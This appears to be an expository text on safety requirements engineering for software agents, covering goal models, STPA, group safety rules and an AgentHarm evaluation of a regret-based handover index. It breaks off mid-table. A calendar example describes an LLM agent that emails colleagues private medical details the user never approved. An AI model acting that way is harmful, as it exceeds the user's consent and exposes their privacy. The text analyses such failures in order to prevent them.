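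An analyst draws two diagrams. The first shows only the actors and their dependencies. The second shows how each actor's tasks and subgoals serve its main goal, and where the actor has alternatives. In *Integrating Requirements Modeling and Safety Analysis*, Ribeiro (2025) draws the first diagram for an insulin pump worn by a person with type 1 diabetes. The patient depends on the pump for a programmed dose. The pump depends on the infusion set, which includes the tube under the skin, to administer the insulin. The infusion set depends on the patient's body to receive it. The patient appears twice, as the pump's operator and as the body under treatment, because the two play different parts in an accident.

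Tropos is an agent-oriented methodology built on i*. Designers using it model actors, goals and dependencies from the first study of an organisation to the design of the software agents, so a programmer can trace an agent's task back to the person who needed it. This makes Tropos well suited to hazard analysis. But a dependency diagram shows only that one actor relies on another, so the analyst still needs a way to work out what happens when the other actor fails to deliver.

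### Adding hazards to the diagrams

Researchers have added safety to i* in three main ways. One of these, ELICERE, borrows from HAZOP. The analyst applies guide words to the elements of an i* model and turns the important deviations into new goals for the system. For the pump's dependency on the infusion set, "no" would suggest a blocked tube and "more" an overdose. This method covers what passes between actors, which the procedure for Gaia roles left out.

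SARSSi*, which Jéssyka Vilela and colleagues published in 2019, adds STPA's search for unsafe control actions. It has six steps and uses the original i* symbols, so it has no separate symbol for hazards. Ribeiro says that it also leaves out the scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely, and that nobody has formally evaluated it. Ribeiro developed a competing method, but readers can check these claims.

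Ribeiro's own language, iStar4Safety, adds the following elements to the 2016 version of i*:

| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | A goal whose failure may lead to an accident, labelled with how serious the accident would be |
| Hazard | A condition that stands in the way of a safety goal, which the analyst can break down into its causes |
| Safety task | An action that deals with a hazard |
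| Safety resource | Something that a safety task needs |
| "Obstructs" link | A line from a hazard to the safety goal that it threatens |

A hazard here is a KAOS obstacle to a safety goal. The language lets analysts record hazards but has no procedure for finding them, so Ribeiro combined it with STPA in a six-step process called RESafety. The analyst first lists losses, hazards, constraints and each actor's responsibilities, then draws the i* diagrams, carries out three STPA steps, and finally adds the findings to the diagrams.

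To get from the diagrams to STPA, RESafety treats an actor that depends on another as the controller of that other actor. The patient depends on the pump for a dose, so the patient controls the pump by programming it. This works for devices that follow commands, but it is doubtful for autonomous agents, because an agent may depend heavily on another that it cannot command and that may decline its requests. Ribeiro had to make an exception even in the pump example. The body depends on the patient to measure blood sugar, so the rule would make the body a controller, and Ribeiro recorded the measurements as feedback instead.

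### From a safety goal to a requirement in an insulin pump

One line of the pump analysis runs as follows:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Losses | Death or injury |
| Hazard | Hypoglycaemia, meaning that blood sugar is too low |
| Safety goal | The system must not give more insulin than prescribed, or give it in unintended circumstances |
| Responsibility | The patient makes sure that the settings match the prescription |
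| Unsafe action | The patient programs a dose higher than prescribed |
| Cause | The patient repeats a dose because the pump gives no feedback about recent insulin |
| Safety requirement | The system must clearly display recent insulin activity before it accepts a new dose |

The requirement applies to the pump even though the patient performs the unsafe action. An analyst who examined only the pump might have found nothing wrong, since it would have delivered the dose the patient entered. The final diagram shows the cause as a hazard and the requirement as a safety task that deals with it.

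The process also covers dangers that involve no control action. Ribeiro adds the case of a patient in critical condition who cannot remember where the pump is. The resulting requirement is for a phone application that makes the pump sound an alarm.

Ribeiro presents traceability as a main benefit of the process, but the example shows how easily people can lose it. The first step defines hazard H1 as low blood sugar, which can cause death or injury, and H2 as high blood sugar, for which it lists only injury. The later tables swap the two labels, so the overdose leads back to H2. A reader who follows the labels therefore finds a risk of injury but not of death, although Ribeiro rates an insulin overdose as generally catastrophic. A program could catch a missing link, but this link exists and points to the wrong hazard, so only a person who reads both entries will notice the error.

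One of the requirements also needs another round of analysis. To protect patients who program a dose for a meal that is then delayed, the pump must suspend or cancel the dose if the patient doesn't confirm the meal in time. A patient who eats but overlooks the prompt would then get no insulin, which leads to the other listed hazard, high blood sugar. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that a goal added to resolve one obstacle may interfere with other goals. RESafety allows repeated rounds, but it has no step that compares each new requirement with all the existing hazards.

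Ribeiro also applied the process to a robotic arm that fetches medicines in a hospital pharmacy. The analysis produced more than 50 unsafe control actions, 290 scenarios and 270 safety requirements. Some requirements are valuable, such as having the arm check whose bag is in place immediately before it drops the medicine, in case someone has swapped the bags. But many repeat the same idea for different actions, and a small team would struggle to keep them all up to date by hand. The software to support the process is still in development.

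Ribeiro evaluated RESafety by giving experts in requirements engineering and safety engineering a questionnaire based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard way to predict whether people will adopt a tool. Six items covered usefulness and six covered ease of use, and open questions let the experts criticise the process. Their views were mostly positive, though they also pointed out limitations and suggested improvements. The evaluation was static, meaning that the experts judged a description of the process and did not use it on a project of their own. Their answers are evidence that practitioners might be willing to try RESafety, but they do not establish whether it finds more hazards than STPA alone or a day spent with a HAZOP team.

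### Deciding in advance when an agent hands over to a person

An agent can resolve an obstacle by handing the task to a person, but if it works unsupervised, it has to do so at the right moment. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes that engineers specify this moment during design, as a safety requirement in a KAOS model. After modelling the goals and the possible responses to each obstacle, designers hold workshops where they ask, "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" For each case, they record the context, the agent's chosen action, the outcome, and a better alternative that was available. The question is a good prompt for finding harm caused by an agent that pursues its goal too well.

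The method then uses two signals while the agent runs. Surprise is a yes-or-no signal that something has happened outside every outcome in the goal model. Regret is meant to capture how much better another action would have been. The agent calculates it from its record of dealing with the user:

P = 0.1 · e^(0.15n)

S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A

Regret index = P · S / T, up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of recent prompts the agent has given the user. L is the user's response time divided by the expected time, and R and A are the rates at which the user refuses and abandons requests. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls by up to 5% after each action, faster when regret is high.

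The thresholds divide the agent's behaviour into levels:

| Regret index | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6, no surprise | Continues as normal and keeps a log |
| Below 0.6, with surprise | Slows down, gathers more information or notifies a person without stopping |
| From 0.6 to the critical threshold (0.8 in one experiment) | Stops what it is doing or switches to a fail-safe mode |
| At or above the critical threshold | Hands over to a person or calls the emergency services |

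Almohammadi and colleagues give the example of a care agent that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected 5, so L = 3. With R = 0.2 and A = 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is 0.135 × 1.58 / 0.8 ≈ 0.27, and the agent carries on. After five, with trust at 0.6, the index is 0.212 × 1.58 / 0.6 ≈ 0.56, just below the threshold.

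However, trust could not have fallen that far in five prompts. It falls by at most 5% per action, so a resident who started with full trust would still be above 0.77. The resident in the example must therefore have already been annoyed with the agent. If a resident starts with full trust and keeps responding in the same way, the formulas give an index of only about 0.35 after five prompts, and it takes nine prompts to pass 0.6. With the settings suggested for life-critical uses, which lower the threshold to 0.4 and make P increase faster, it takes four prompts to pass the threshold.

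### Does the regret index measure danger?

Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each. At every step the simulated user resisted the agent with a probability of 0.7, and something surprising happened with a probability of 0.2, independently of the resistance. The main test was a frozen sensor that reports no surprises:

| Version | Runs ending in failure | Average steps before intervention |
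|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 4.1 |
| Trust held constant | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise signal only | 96% | 72.0 |

They conclude from these figures that the method almost eliminates silent failures and detects risk 17.5 times faster than a system that relies on sensors alone. But the system in the last row can act only when its sensor reports a surprise, and the sensor is frozen in this test, so the system was bound to lose. A fairer comparison would include a second sensor, or a simple timer that calls a carer when the first sensor has been silent for too long. That costs little, and an engineer would probably try it first.

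The definition of failure is also a problem. A run fails when trust runs out, but trust is part of the index, and the method manages it. No falls or medication errors occur in the simulation. The result therefore shows that the method keeps trust within bounds, which is a useful check on the program but provides little evidence about injuries. Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, since they count false alarms against the index's threshold rather than actual safety.

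In the care example, a resident tries to stand up, and the agent gives only a spoken prompt when it should have called a carer. Almohammadi and colleagues rate this as high regret (0.6 or more) and refer to the medicine example for the numbers, but that example reaches only 0.56 and involves no fall. Suppose instead that the resident answers the first prompt politely and on time, then stands up anyway. L is 1, R and A are 0, and the index is about 0.06, so the agent continues as normal while the resident falls.

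The index rises when a resident has fallen and cannot answer, because the response time keeps growing. Friction with the user is therefore sometimes a sign of danger, but it is a late one, and people can also be irritated when they are safe. A designer who applied obstacle analysis to the goal of safe movement would get a more direct trigger. For example, the agent must call a carer whenever a resident with a high risk of falling starts to stand up alone.

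The second test used AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios that check whether a language model will use software tools for harmful purposes such as fraud. Almohammadi and colleagues applied the index to recorded runs. The share of scenarios blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 175 to 189 scenarios) and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. Five other models refused less than 7% of the scenarios, and their rates changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Their low rates are partly an artefact, because Almohammadi and colleagues searched these models' chat replies for words of refusal and counted "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance.

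AgentHarm has no user whose response time could be measured, so Almohammadi and colleagues replaced L with a fixed score for each type of harm: 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright violations. With no refusals or abandoned requests, the formulas then stop cybercrime at the second tool call, fraud at the fifth and copyright violations at the seventh, whatever the calls contain. This is too late if the model does the damage in its first call, and a system that has already classified a request as cybercrime need not wait for a second. Almohammadi and colleagues report no test on harmless tasks, so it is unknown how much legitimate work would be interrupted in exchange for the 6.7-point rise for Claude Haiku 4.5.

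Designers can treat the handover to a person as a requirement, with a threshold that people can inspect before the agent runs, without using this index. They could keep the workshops and the levels of response and replace the formula with measures of physical danger for each hazard.

### Goals that nobody stated

A goal model can reveal only threats to goals that someone thought to write down. This is a serious objection, though KAOS partly addresses it when what is missing is a fact rather than a goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that a set of obstacles is complete only relative to what the analyst knows about the domain. In the runway example, the three obstacles are a complete set if the wheels always turn when they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. If nobody is sure of that, the procedure produces one more candidate obstacle: the aircraft is moving, none of the three conditions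 applies, and the wheels still aren't turning. The analyst can then ask a pilot or a tyre engineer whether this is possible.

A missing goal raises no such question. Ribeiro's general description of insulin pumps mentions electric shock and infection, but the worked example includes only low and high blood sugar as hazards. The omission is reasonable in an illustration, but an engineer who received only the finished diagrams would see every hazard linked to a requirement and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

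Analysts can reduce the problem by asking why each goal is there. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a pump that limits flooding in a mine so that miners don't drown. Once the model includes the goal of keeping miners from drowning, designers can protect it directly, with an alarm and an evacuation that work even when there is too much water for the pump. Starting from losses, as RESafety does, also helps, because a loss counts whether or not any actor in the diagram is trying to prevent it. The analyst can therefore include harm to a passer-by who has no part in the system. The list of losses still depends on who draws it up, as do the hazard lists behind a fault tree and the ideas of a HAZOP team.

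Goals that belong to no single agent are especially easy to leave out. In a satellite formation, for example, each satellite's goal is to reach its own position, and the planner's goal is to use fuel evenly. Keeping the satellites apart is a goal for the whole formation, so a team that writes goals agent by agent may never put it in the model.

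## Setting safety rules for the whole group of agents

Designers can protect a satellite formation by forbidding any satellite from coming within, say, 100 metres of another, whatever its role or goal. A rule like this applies to every agent in the group and leaves each one free to pursue its own goals within the limit. Ships, cars and aircraft already avoid each other largely by following such rules.

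### Agents that are safe alone and dangerous together

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both aircraft had working collision-avoidance devices, which signaled the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed their device, but the passenger crew descended because a ground controller told them to. Each instruction to descend would have been safe if the other crew had not descended too.

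*Defining and Decomposing Safety Policy for Systems of Systems* (Hall-May and Kelly, 2005) cites this accident as a case where two aircraft apparently followed the rules and still collided. An analyst who studied either aircraft alone might well have found nothing wrong.

A system of systems, in their usage, is a network of systems that each work independently but serve a common purpose, as in air traffic. Different organisations design, build and operate the parts, so no single person can know all the ways in which they might interact. Hall-May and Kelly therefore propose to limit the interactions with a safety policy, a set of rules stating what each agent may do and must do in a given environment. (They count piloted aircraft and soldiers as agents, as well as machines run by software.)

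In a simple example, a mother sends her child out for milk, with instructions not to talk to strangers and to use the pedestrian crossing. The same rules apply if the child is buying bread. The best argument for putting safety in group rules is that they can stay the same when an agent's role or goals change, whereas an analysis of that role or those goals needs redoing. Group rules also don't require anyone to know how an agent works internally, so an agent from an unknown manufacturer can join if it can follow them.

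Pynadath and Tambe, two researchers on software agents, argued that people cannot reasonably write enough safety conditions to determine an agent's correct behaviour completely. Hall-May and Kelly accept this point in *Using Agent-Based Modelling Approaches* (2006), but reply that a safety policy for the group only has to rule out the dangerous things the agents are able to do.

The rules still depend partly on what the agents can do. A child who cannot recognise a pedestrian crossing cannot obey the second instruction. Every rule therefore places a requirement on the design of each agent, and an old system may need expensive changes before it can comply.

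### Gaia's organisational rules

The later version of Gaia includes rules for the whole group, which Zambonelli and colleagues call organisational rules. These govern the relations between roles and between interactions, and are divided into safety rules and liveness rules, like the responsibilities in a role schema. In a system that manages papers for a conference, a safety rule might be that nobody reviews their own paper, and a liveness rule might be that every paper eventually gets three reviews.

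The rule against reviewing one's own paper does not fit in the author schema or the reviewer schema, because an agent could perform both roles perfectly and still break it. A similar rule could prevent one agent from holding both a role and the role that checks it.

Hall-May and Kelly complain that methods for designing multi-agent systems often mention organisational rules but rarely explain how to derive them. Dehlinger and Lutz found the same lack of guidance for the safety line of the role schema. Such guidance is harder to provide for group rules because the group as a whole has no list of activities and data.

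### Working back from the Rules of the Air

To find out how people derive such rules, Hall-May and Kelly reconstructed the reasoning behind the British Rules of the Air, which tell pilots what to do but not why. They assumed that all the rules serve one goal, preventing collisions, and divided it into avoiding other aircraft and avoiding the ground and fixed objects. To avoid other aircraft, a pilot must stay aware of them, help their pilots stay aware of him or her, and keep the aircraft under control. Hall-May and Kelly continued dividing the goals until each was something a person or a program could carry out.

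They adapted the patterns for dividing a goal from KAOS goal refinement:

| Pattern | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| By capability | Aircraft with instruments choose their altitude by the direction in which they are flying, and other aircraft need a different rule | All altimeters use the same pressure setting |
| By cooperating agents | The overtaking aircraft turns right to keep clear, and the aircraft ahead has right of way | The overtaking pilot has seen the other aircraft, which will not turn into the same space |
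| By milestone | The pilot obtains a forecast, then does not take off if the destination will have poor visibility or low cloud | The forecast is good enough, and stays good enough during the flight |
| By separate cases | Minimum visibility differs between controlled and uncontrolled airspace | Every region belongs to exactly one category |
| By overlapping cases | Different right-of-way rules cover aircraft that are converging, meeting head-on, overtaking, landing or on the ground | The list covers every conflict, and a further rule settles the overlaps |
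| By linked duties | Pilots must see other aircraft and make their own visible | Both duties are necessary |

The altitude rule shows how much can depend on what other agents do. Below a certain height, pilots use the quadrantal rule, which gives each quarter of the compass its own set of altitudes, 500 feet from those of the neighbouring quarter. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure, so the rule works only if every altimeter is set to 1013.2 hectopascals. Near sea level, one hectopascal corresponds to nearly 30 feet, so a pilot whose setting is wrong by 17 or 18 hectopascals could lose the whole 500 feet of separation, and the pilot of the other aircraft would have no way of knowing.

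The published diagram mistakenly applies both the quadrantal rule and the semicircular rule, which divides the compass into two halves, to aircraft below 24,500 feet. This leaves aircraft above that altitude with no rule, so one "below" should presumably read "above". A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by checking that the cases cover every altitude exactly once.

The choice of pattern also affects the rules. If knowing the weather is a milestone to reach once, a forecast before take-off is enough. If it is a condition to maintain, Hall-May and Kelly add a new forecast every two hours, assuming that this is often enough. But a ban on taking off doesn't help a pilot who learns of a storm in mid-flight, so the policy then needs another rule, such as landing at the nearest aerodrome. The patterns help people think of rules, but two competent teams could still end up with different ones.

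Hall-May and Kelly draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Engineers normally use this notation for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. KAOS users can prove that meeting a set of subgoals guarantees the original goal. Users of Goal Structuring Notation only argue that it does, but they write their assumptions beside each division of a goal into subgoals, where a pilot or an altimeter engineer can dispute them.

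### Three viewpoints for a new system

A new system has no existing rules to work back from, so Hall-May and Kelly suggest modelling it from three viewpoints. Their example is a military operation against guerrillas, in which a drone finds targets, artillery fires on them from a distance, and helicopters carry in infantry to finish the attack. All of them communicate through a shared picture of the battlefield that a theatre command maintains.

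The **agent viewpoint** covers what each agent can do, who depends on whom, and which messages they plan to exchange. Hall-May and Kelly build it with PASSI, another agent-oriented methodology. In the example, the artillery and the infantry both act at the target but never communicate directly. The mission doesn't require them to, yet the infantry could be at the target when the artillery fires. Here the model reveals a hazard, and the hazard leads to four rules:

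- The infantry must report its location to theatre command at least every ten minutes.
- The artillery must not fire on the infantry's last known location.
- The artillery must warn theatre command at least ten minutes before it attacks.
- The infantry must stay out of any area that the shared picture marks as a current artillery target.

The **causal viewpoint** covers everything that influences a decision, including chance and the unplanned effects of other agents' actions. Hall-May and Kelly draw it as a multi-agent influence diagram, which links decisions and chance events with arrows. They use the diagram only to show these influences, not to calculate the best decisions. It links the drone's report to the artillery's decision to fire through the drone's sensor, the network and the older contents of the shared picture, any of which could be wrong. This suggests a rule that the artillery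 must confirm a target with a second source before firing, though Hall-May and Kelly do not work it out in detail.

The **domain viewpoint** covers what the agents' terms mean. Two agents may use the word "target" for different things, or write positions in different formats. Hall-May and Kelly recall the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because of a mix-up between imperial and metric units. A rule requiring the infantry to report its location must therefore also specify the format, or the artillery may avoid the wrong place.

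The four rules need more work from the causal viewpoint. In ten minutes, soldiers walking at 5 kilometres per hour cover more than 800 metres, and a helicopter at 200 kilometres per hour covers 33 kilometres. The artillery therefore has to avoid a wide area around the infantry's last reported position, and the report is almost useless while the infantry is in the air. The last two rules provide a backup but rely on the same shared picture. If the network fails, the artillery sees an old location and the infantry sees no warning. A fifth rule could forbid the artillery to fire near the infantry's planned area when the latest report is more than ten minutes old.

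### The case against "hazard"

Hall-May and Kelly derive safety rules from hazards, but Cant and Mahony (2012), in *Safety Protocols*, propose leaving out the hazards. They worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, where they had seen safety programmes in which almost the only argument for safety was that people had done a lot of analysis.

They blame the notion of hazard for much of this. A release of dangerous energy counts as a hazard, and so does any signal that could cause the release and any event that could cause the signal. The definition sets no limit on this chain, so analysts can never be confident that their list is complete. They share Leveson's complaint that the usual techniques need a detailed design, although the purpose is to decide what the system should do before anyone builds it. Because these techniques concentrate on failures, analysts can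 spend weeks on behaviour that the design already rules out.

Cant and Mahony would begin by listing dangerous flows, such as kinetic energy, heat, poisons and explosives. The list is long but finite, and existing safety guidance covers much of it. Engineers then write a safety policy that protects people from these flows by eliminating or containing the flows, keeping people away, or giving people protection. Finally, they write a safety protocol, which gives each system its own requirements so that together the systems carry out the policy.

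The case study is a warship that uses radar and lasers to guide missiles towards incoming threats. The ship's combat management system marks out a tactical region, which must exclude a buffer zone around every friendly ship and manned aircraft. Missiles, lasers and the guidance radar may operate only inside this region. The protocol turns this policy into 13 requirements for three systems. For example, the guidance system must release a target as soon as the straight path to it is no longer safe, and a missile must destroy itself promptly when the guidance system releases its target.

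From these requirements Cant and Mahony argue that a missile never leaves the region. It starts inside, some distance from the edge. While the guidance system holds the target, the path ahead lies inside the region. When it releases the target, the missile destroys itself before it reaches the edge. If *v* is the missile's speed, *t* the time from release to destruction and *d* the distance to the edge, the last step requires

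v · t < d

A missile that travels at 1,000 metres per second and takes half a second to respond needs a margin of more than 500 metres. Cant and Mahony leave these tolerances for later, but their argument is short enough for a reviewer to check, unlike those in many hazard reports.

### How engineers can tell whether the rules suffice

Engineers have to specify what a set of rules must prevent before they can call it sufficient. Cant and Mahony's policy is meant to prevent people from coming into contact with dangerous flows at harmful levels. Leveson and Thomas would call a missile outside the tactical region a hazard, and would get Cant and Mahony's rule by requiring the missile to stay inside that region. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but there is also a useful warning in it against endless searches for remote causes.

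But the search for causes is also how engineers discover that a rule is inadequate. For example, a missile could destroy itself just inside the region and its fragments could injure people on a friendly ship outside it, even though all 13 requirements hold. The buffer zone may be wide enough to prevent this, but engineers have to think of the fragments before choosing its width. Cant and Mahony concede much of this by saying that engineers may have to challenge proposed constraints with accident scenarios. They also took their information about the warship from an earlier case study that used hazard analysis, so the example does not show that a team could have reached the same rules without that analysis.

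A list of dangerous flows also misses harm caused by something not arriving. An insulin pump that delivers nothing releases no energy or poison, and neither does an ambulance that stays at its station. An analyst who starts from losses will include both cases.

Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, agree with two of the criticisms, that "hazard" has no universally agreed definition and that no deterministic method finds all the hazards of a system. However, they treat safety analysis as a practical activity, which can be useful without being complete. The complaint that hazard analysis focuses on failing parts inside the system applies to some techniques more than to the concept itself. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends identifying hazards at the level of the whole system, including the people and organisations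 around the software.

In *Hazard prevention in mission plans for aerial vehicles based on soft institutions*, Correa da Silva, Chung and colleagues (2017) design the messages between drones and air traffic control in airspace shared with piloted aircraft. In the first version, a drone asks for permission to take off and the controller grants it. They then consider the hazard that the reply never arrives, and suggest two rules to address it. The controller should keep sending the permission until the drone acknowledges it, and the drone should stop waiting after a set time.

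Resending messages makes the exchange between a drone and the runway controller more reliable, but a lost reply only leaves the drone on the ground. Repeated messages could be more dangerous. If a delayed copy of a takeoff permission arrives after the controller has given the runway to another aircraft, the drone may take off into that aircraft's path. Each permission should therefore expire after a short time. Designers are much more likely to notice this danger if they start from the hazard of two aircraft on one runway than if they check whether each message gets through.

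### Rules that conflict

Safety rules can prevent a system from doing its job. Hall-May and Kelly mention work-to-rule strikes, in which employees slow an organisation down by following every rule. People normally use their judgement to cope with rules that are vague or too strict, but the designers of an unmanned aircraft cannot rely on such judgement.

The warship has a more serious conflict. Its tactical region must always exclude friendly aircraft, and Cant and Mahony acknowledge that this may make it impossible to respond effectively to an incoming missile. The missile threatens the people on the ship as well as the mission, so protecting the crew of a friendly aircraft could endanger everyone on board. That may be the right choice, but commanders should make it knowingly, and they won't see it in a policy that lists only the dangers from the ship's own equipment.

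Rules can also conflict. In the Rules of the Air, an aircraft on its final approach has right of way, and so does an aircraft that another is overtaking. If a fast aircraft on final approach catches up with a slower one that is not landing, each has right of way under a different rule. The five right-of-way situations make ten pairs, and 20 situations would make 190. Some pairs cannot occur together, but the designers have to consider every pair and write a further rule for each real overlap.

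*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2021) notes that an autonomous car cannot satisfy every rule all the time, so its designers must decide which ones it may break. A car behind a broken-down van, for instance, may have to cross a solid line or wait indefinitely. One solution is to rank the rules in advance, so that the car breaks the least important one. Agents that have to coordinate also need the same ranking. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, one crew gave priority to the controller's instructions and the other followed its collision-avoidance device. The investigators found that the published guidance on the devices was incomplete and partly contradictory. Aviation authorities later stated explicitly that pilots should follow the device.

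### Agents that belong to someone else

A group rule protects people only as far as the agents follow it, and the designers may control only a few of the agents. Correa da Silva and colleagues treat an aircraft that does not follow the certified protocols as outside the system. It can still influence the system, but design decisions do not apply to it. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a hobbyist's drone that is outside the system can still hit an airliner. Cai and colleagues add that other agents can deliberately make safety impossible. For example, a car that keeps a safe distance from the car in front can do little about a driver who swerves into its side.

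Designers can still decide what their own agents do when others break the rules. For example, the overtaking rule could include an instruction to drop back if the aircraft ahead turns into the overtaking aircraft's path. To write such instructions, designers can ask, for each assumption beside a division of the policy, what their agent could observe if that assumption were false. Some violations cannot be observed. A pilot cannot see another aircraft's altimeter setting, so protection against a wrong setting has to come from something independent of the rule, such as a collision-avoidance device.

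Business software now raises the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers LLM agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions, when they interact across organisations. One of its aims is to identify coordination gaps that markets and voluntary standards fail to close. For example, if a rule made every company's purchasing agent pause before a large order, a company that ignored it would get the goods first, while the others would bear part of the risk. A company can impose its rules on a supplier's agents only through a contract or a shared platform that rejects messages from agents that don't comply.

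Even willing owners replace their agents over time. Hall-May and Kelly warn that new agents may have abilities that nobody considered when writing the policy, and that an owner may withdraw an ability the policy relies on. Looser rules could accommodate these changes, but they would also permit more dangerous behaviour. If the policy's assumptions are recorded, whoever admits a new agent can check it against them. For example, the operator of a drone without a pressure altimeter would discover before its first flight that the quadrantal rule cannot apply to it.

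## Analysing control actions and feedback

The rule that the artillery must not fire on the infantry's last known location protects the soldiers only if their reports arrive and the gunners act on them. An analyst can study these dependencies by asking who can command what, what each party knows, and how that knowledge could be wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is built around these questions. Analysts use it to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in some situation.

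### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had software that was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Leveson and Thomas explain that the leg sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not meant to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the processor load. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

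No part of the lander broke. An analyst using a failure table might have found the false signal under "incorrect value", but only by treating the sensors' normal behaviour as a failure.

Leveson and Thomas trace this weakness to the way the older methods divide a system into parts, study each part separately and combine the results. That works if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. Agents usually break both conditions because each responds to what the others do. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when the people and programs controlling a system do not keep its behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible cause.

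STPA also covers the hazard of two satellites on crossing paths, which the guide words for roles and data did not describe. The analyst asks when a correct list of new positions would be unsafe, and an obvious answer is when the routes to those positions cross.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas demonstrate STPA on the automatic brake controller of an airliner, which slows the aircraft after landing.

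1. **Define the losses and hazards.** They suggest no more than about ten hazards for the whole system. None should name a component, because that would narrow the search for causes too early.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Height in the diagram represents authority, so air traffic control is above the flight crew, and the crew is above the brake controller.
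3. **List the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks when it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Build loss scenarios.** These explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

The second step can reveal design flaws on its own. The analyst assigns each controller its responsibilities, then works out what information it needs to carry them out and which feedback could supply it. A responsibility with no matching feedback is a flaw in the design. For example, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes when the aircraft skids, so it needs to detect skidding, which it can do from the speed of the wheels.

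A line in the diagram means that one controller can send a command to another, not that the other will obey. This suits agents, which may decline a request.

In the third step, the analyst considers four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example for the brake controller |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | It does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it |
| Giving the command | It brakes during a normal takeoff, or brakes too weakly or unevenly after landing |
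| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Every entry must state the situation, since braking is dangerous during takeoff but necessary after landing. It also names the hazard that the control action could lead to. Negating the entry gives a safety requirement, such as "the controller must not brake during a normal takeoff".

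Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, because a command is either given or not, and one that is given can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst can still miss unsafe actions, because they have to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe, and no procedure can list them all.

### How a wrong picture leads to an unsafe action

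Every controller acts on a process model, which represents the thing it controls and the surroundings. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it may be a few stored values. The controller updates the model from feedback, so missing, late or false feedback can lead to a dangerous command even when the decision rule is sound.

When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, two controllers, the software and the pilots, had incorrect models of the aircraft's state. The aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore treated it as still flying and kept the thrust reversers locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop faster. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

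Feedback is only one place to look for causes. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, use an example from their work at Google, where an engineer should return a faulty online service to its previous version but the service stays as it is:

| Where the problem lies | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision | Two teams share on-call duty, and the engineer wrongly thinks that the other team is responding |
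| The feedback | The alerts go to the wrong group |
| The path of the command | Another release is in progress and blocks the return to the old version |
| The controlled process | The old version needs a supporting service that has since been shut down |

An analysis of the engineer's role alone could easily miss the last two cases, because the engineer makes the right decision and gives the right command in both.

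### From values to enforceable rules in a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to LLM agents that call software tools. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can call `list_events`, which returns all events with their details, `update_event`, which changes an event, and `send_email`, which sends a message.

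In one scenario, the user adds an appointment at noon the next day for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment. Each tool works correctly, but the user has approved only the move, not the contents of the email.

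To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues start from what people value and turn each value into a loss:

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | REQ1: notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information (such as a personal reason for the change) unless the user explicitly authorises it |
| Other attendees | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | REQ2: whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees |

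A language model may follow such requirements most of the time, but nobody can prove that it always will. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate each one into a specification that a separate program can check:

- **SPEC1:** Event details are private to people who do not attend the event. Information derived from private information is at least as private, although the user may explicitly confirm privacy labels. No email may contain data that is private with respect to its recipient.
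- **SPEC2:** Each call to `update_event` must be directly followed by one `send_email` to every attendee.

The first rule restricts where information can flow, and the second restricts the order of events. In symbols, let R(d) be the set of people who may see a piece of data d. SPEC1 then has two parts:

If an email to person p contains d, then p ∈ R(d).

If d′ is derived from d, then R(d′) ⊆ R(d).

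SPEC1 can protect appointment titles that a filter for sensitive words might miss. The filter has to recognise that a title suggests a medical problem, and it may fail if the title is only a doctor's name. Under SPEC1, both kinds of title are private by default because Bob does not attend the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues then divide enforcement into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Example |
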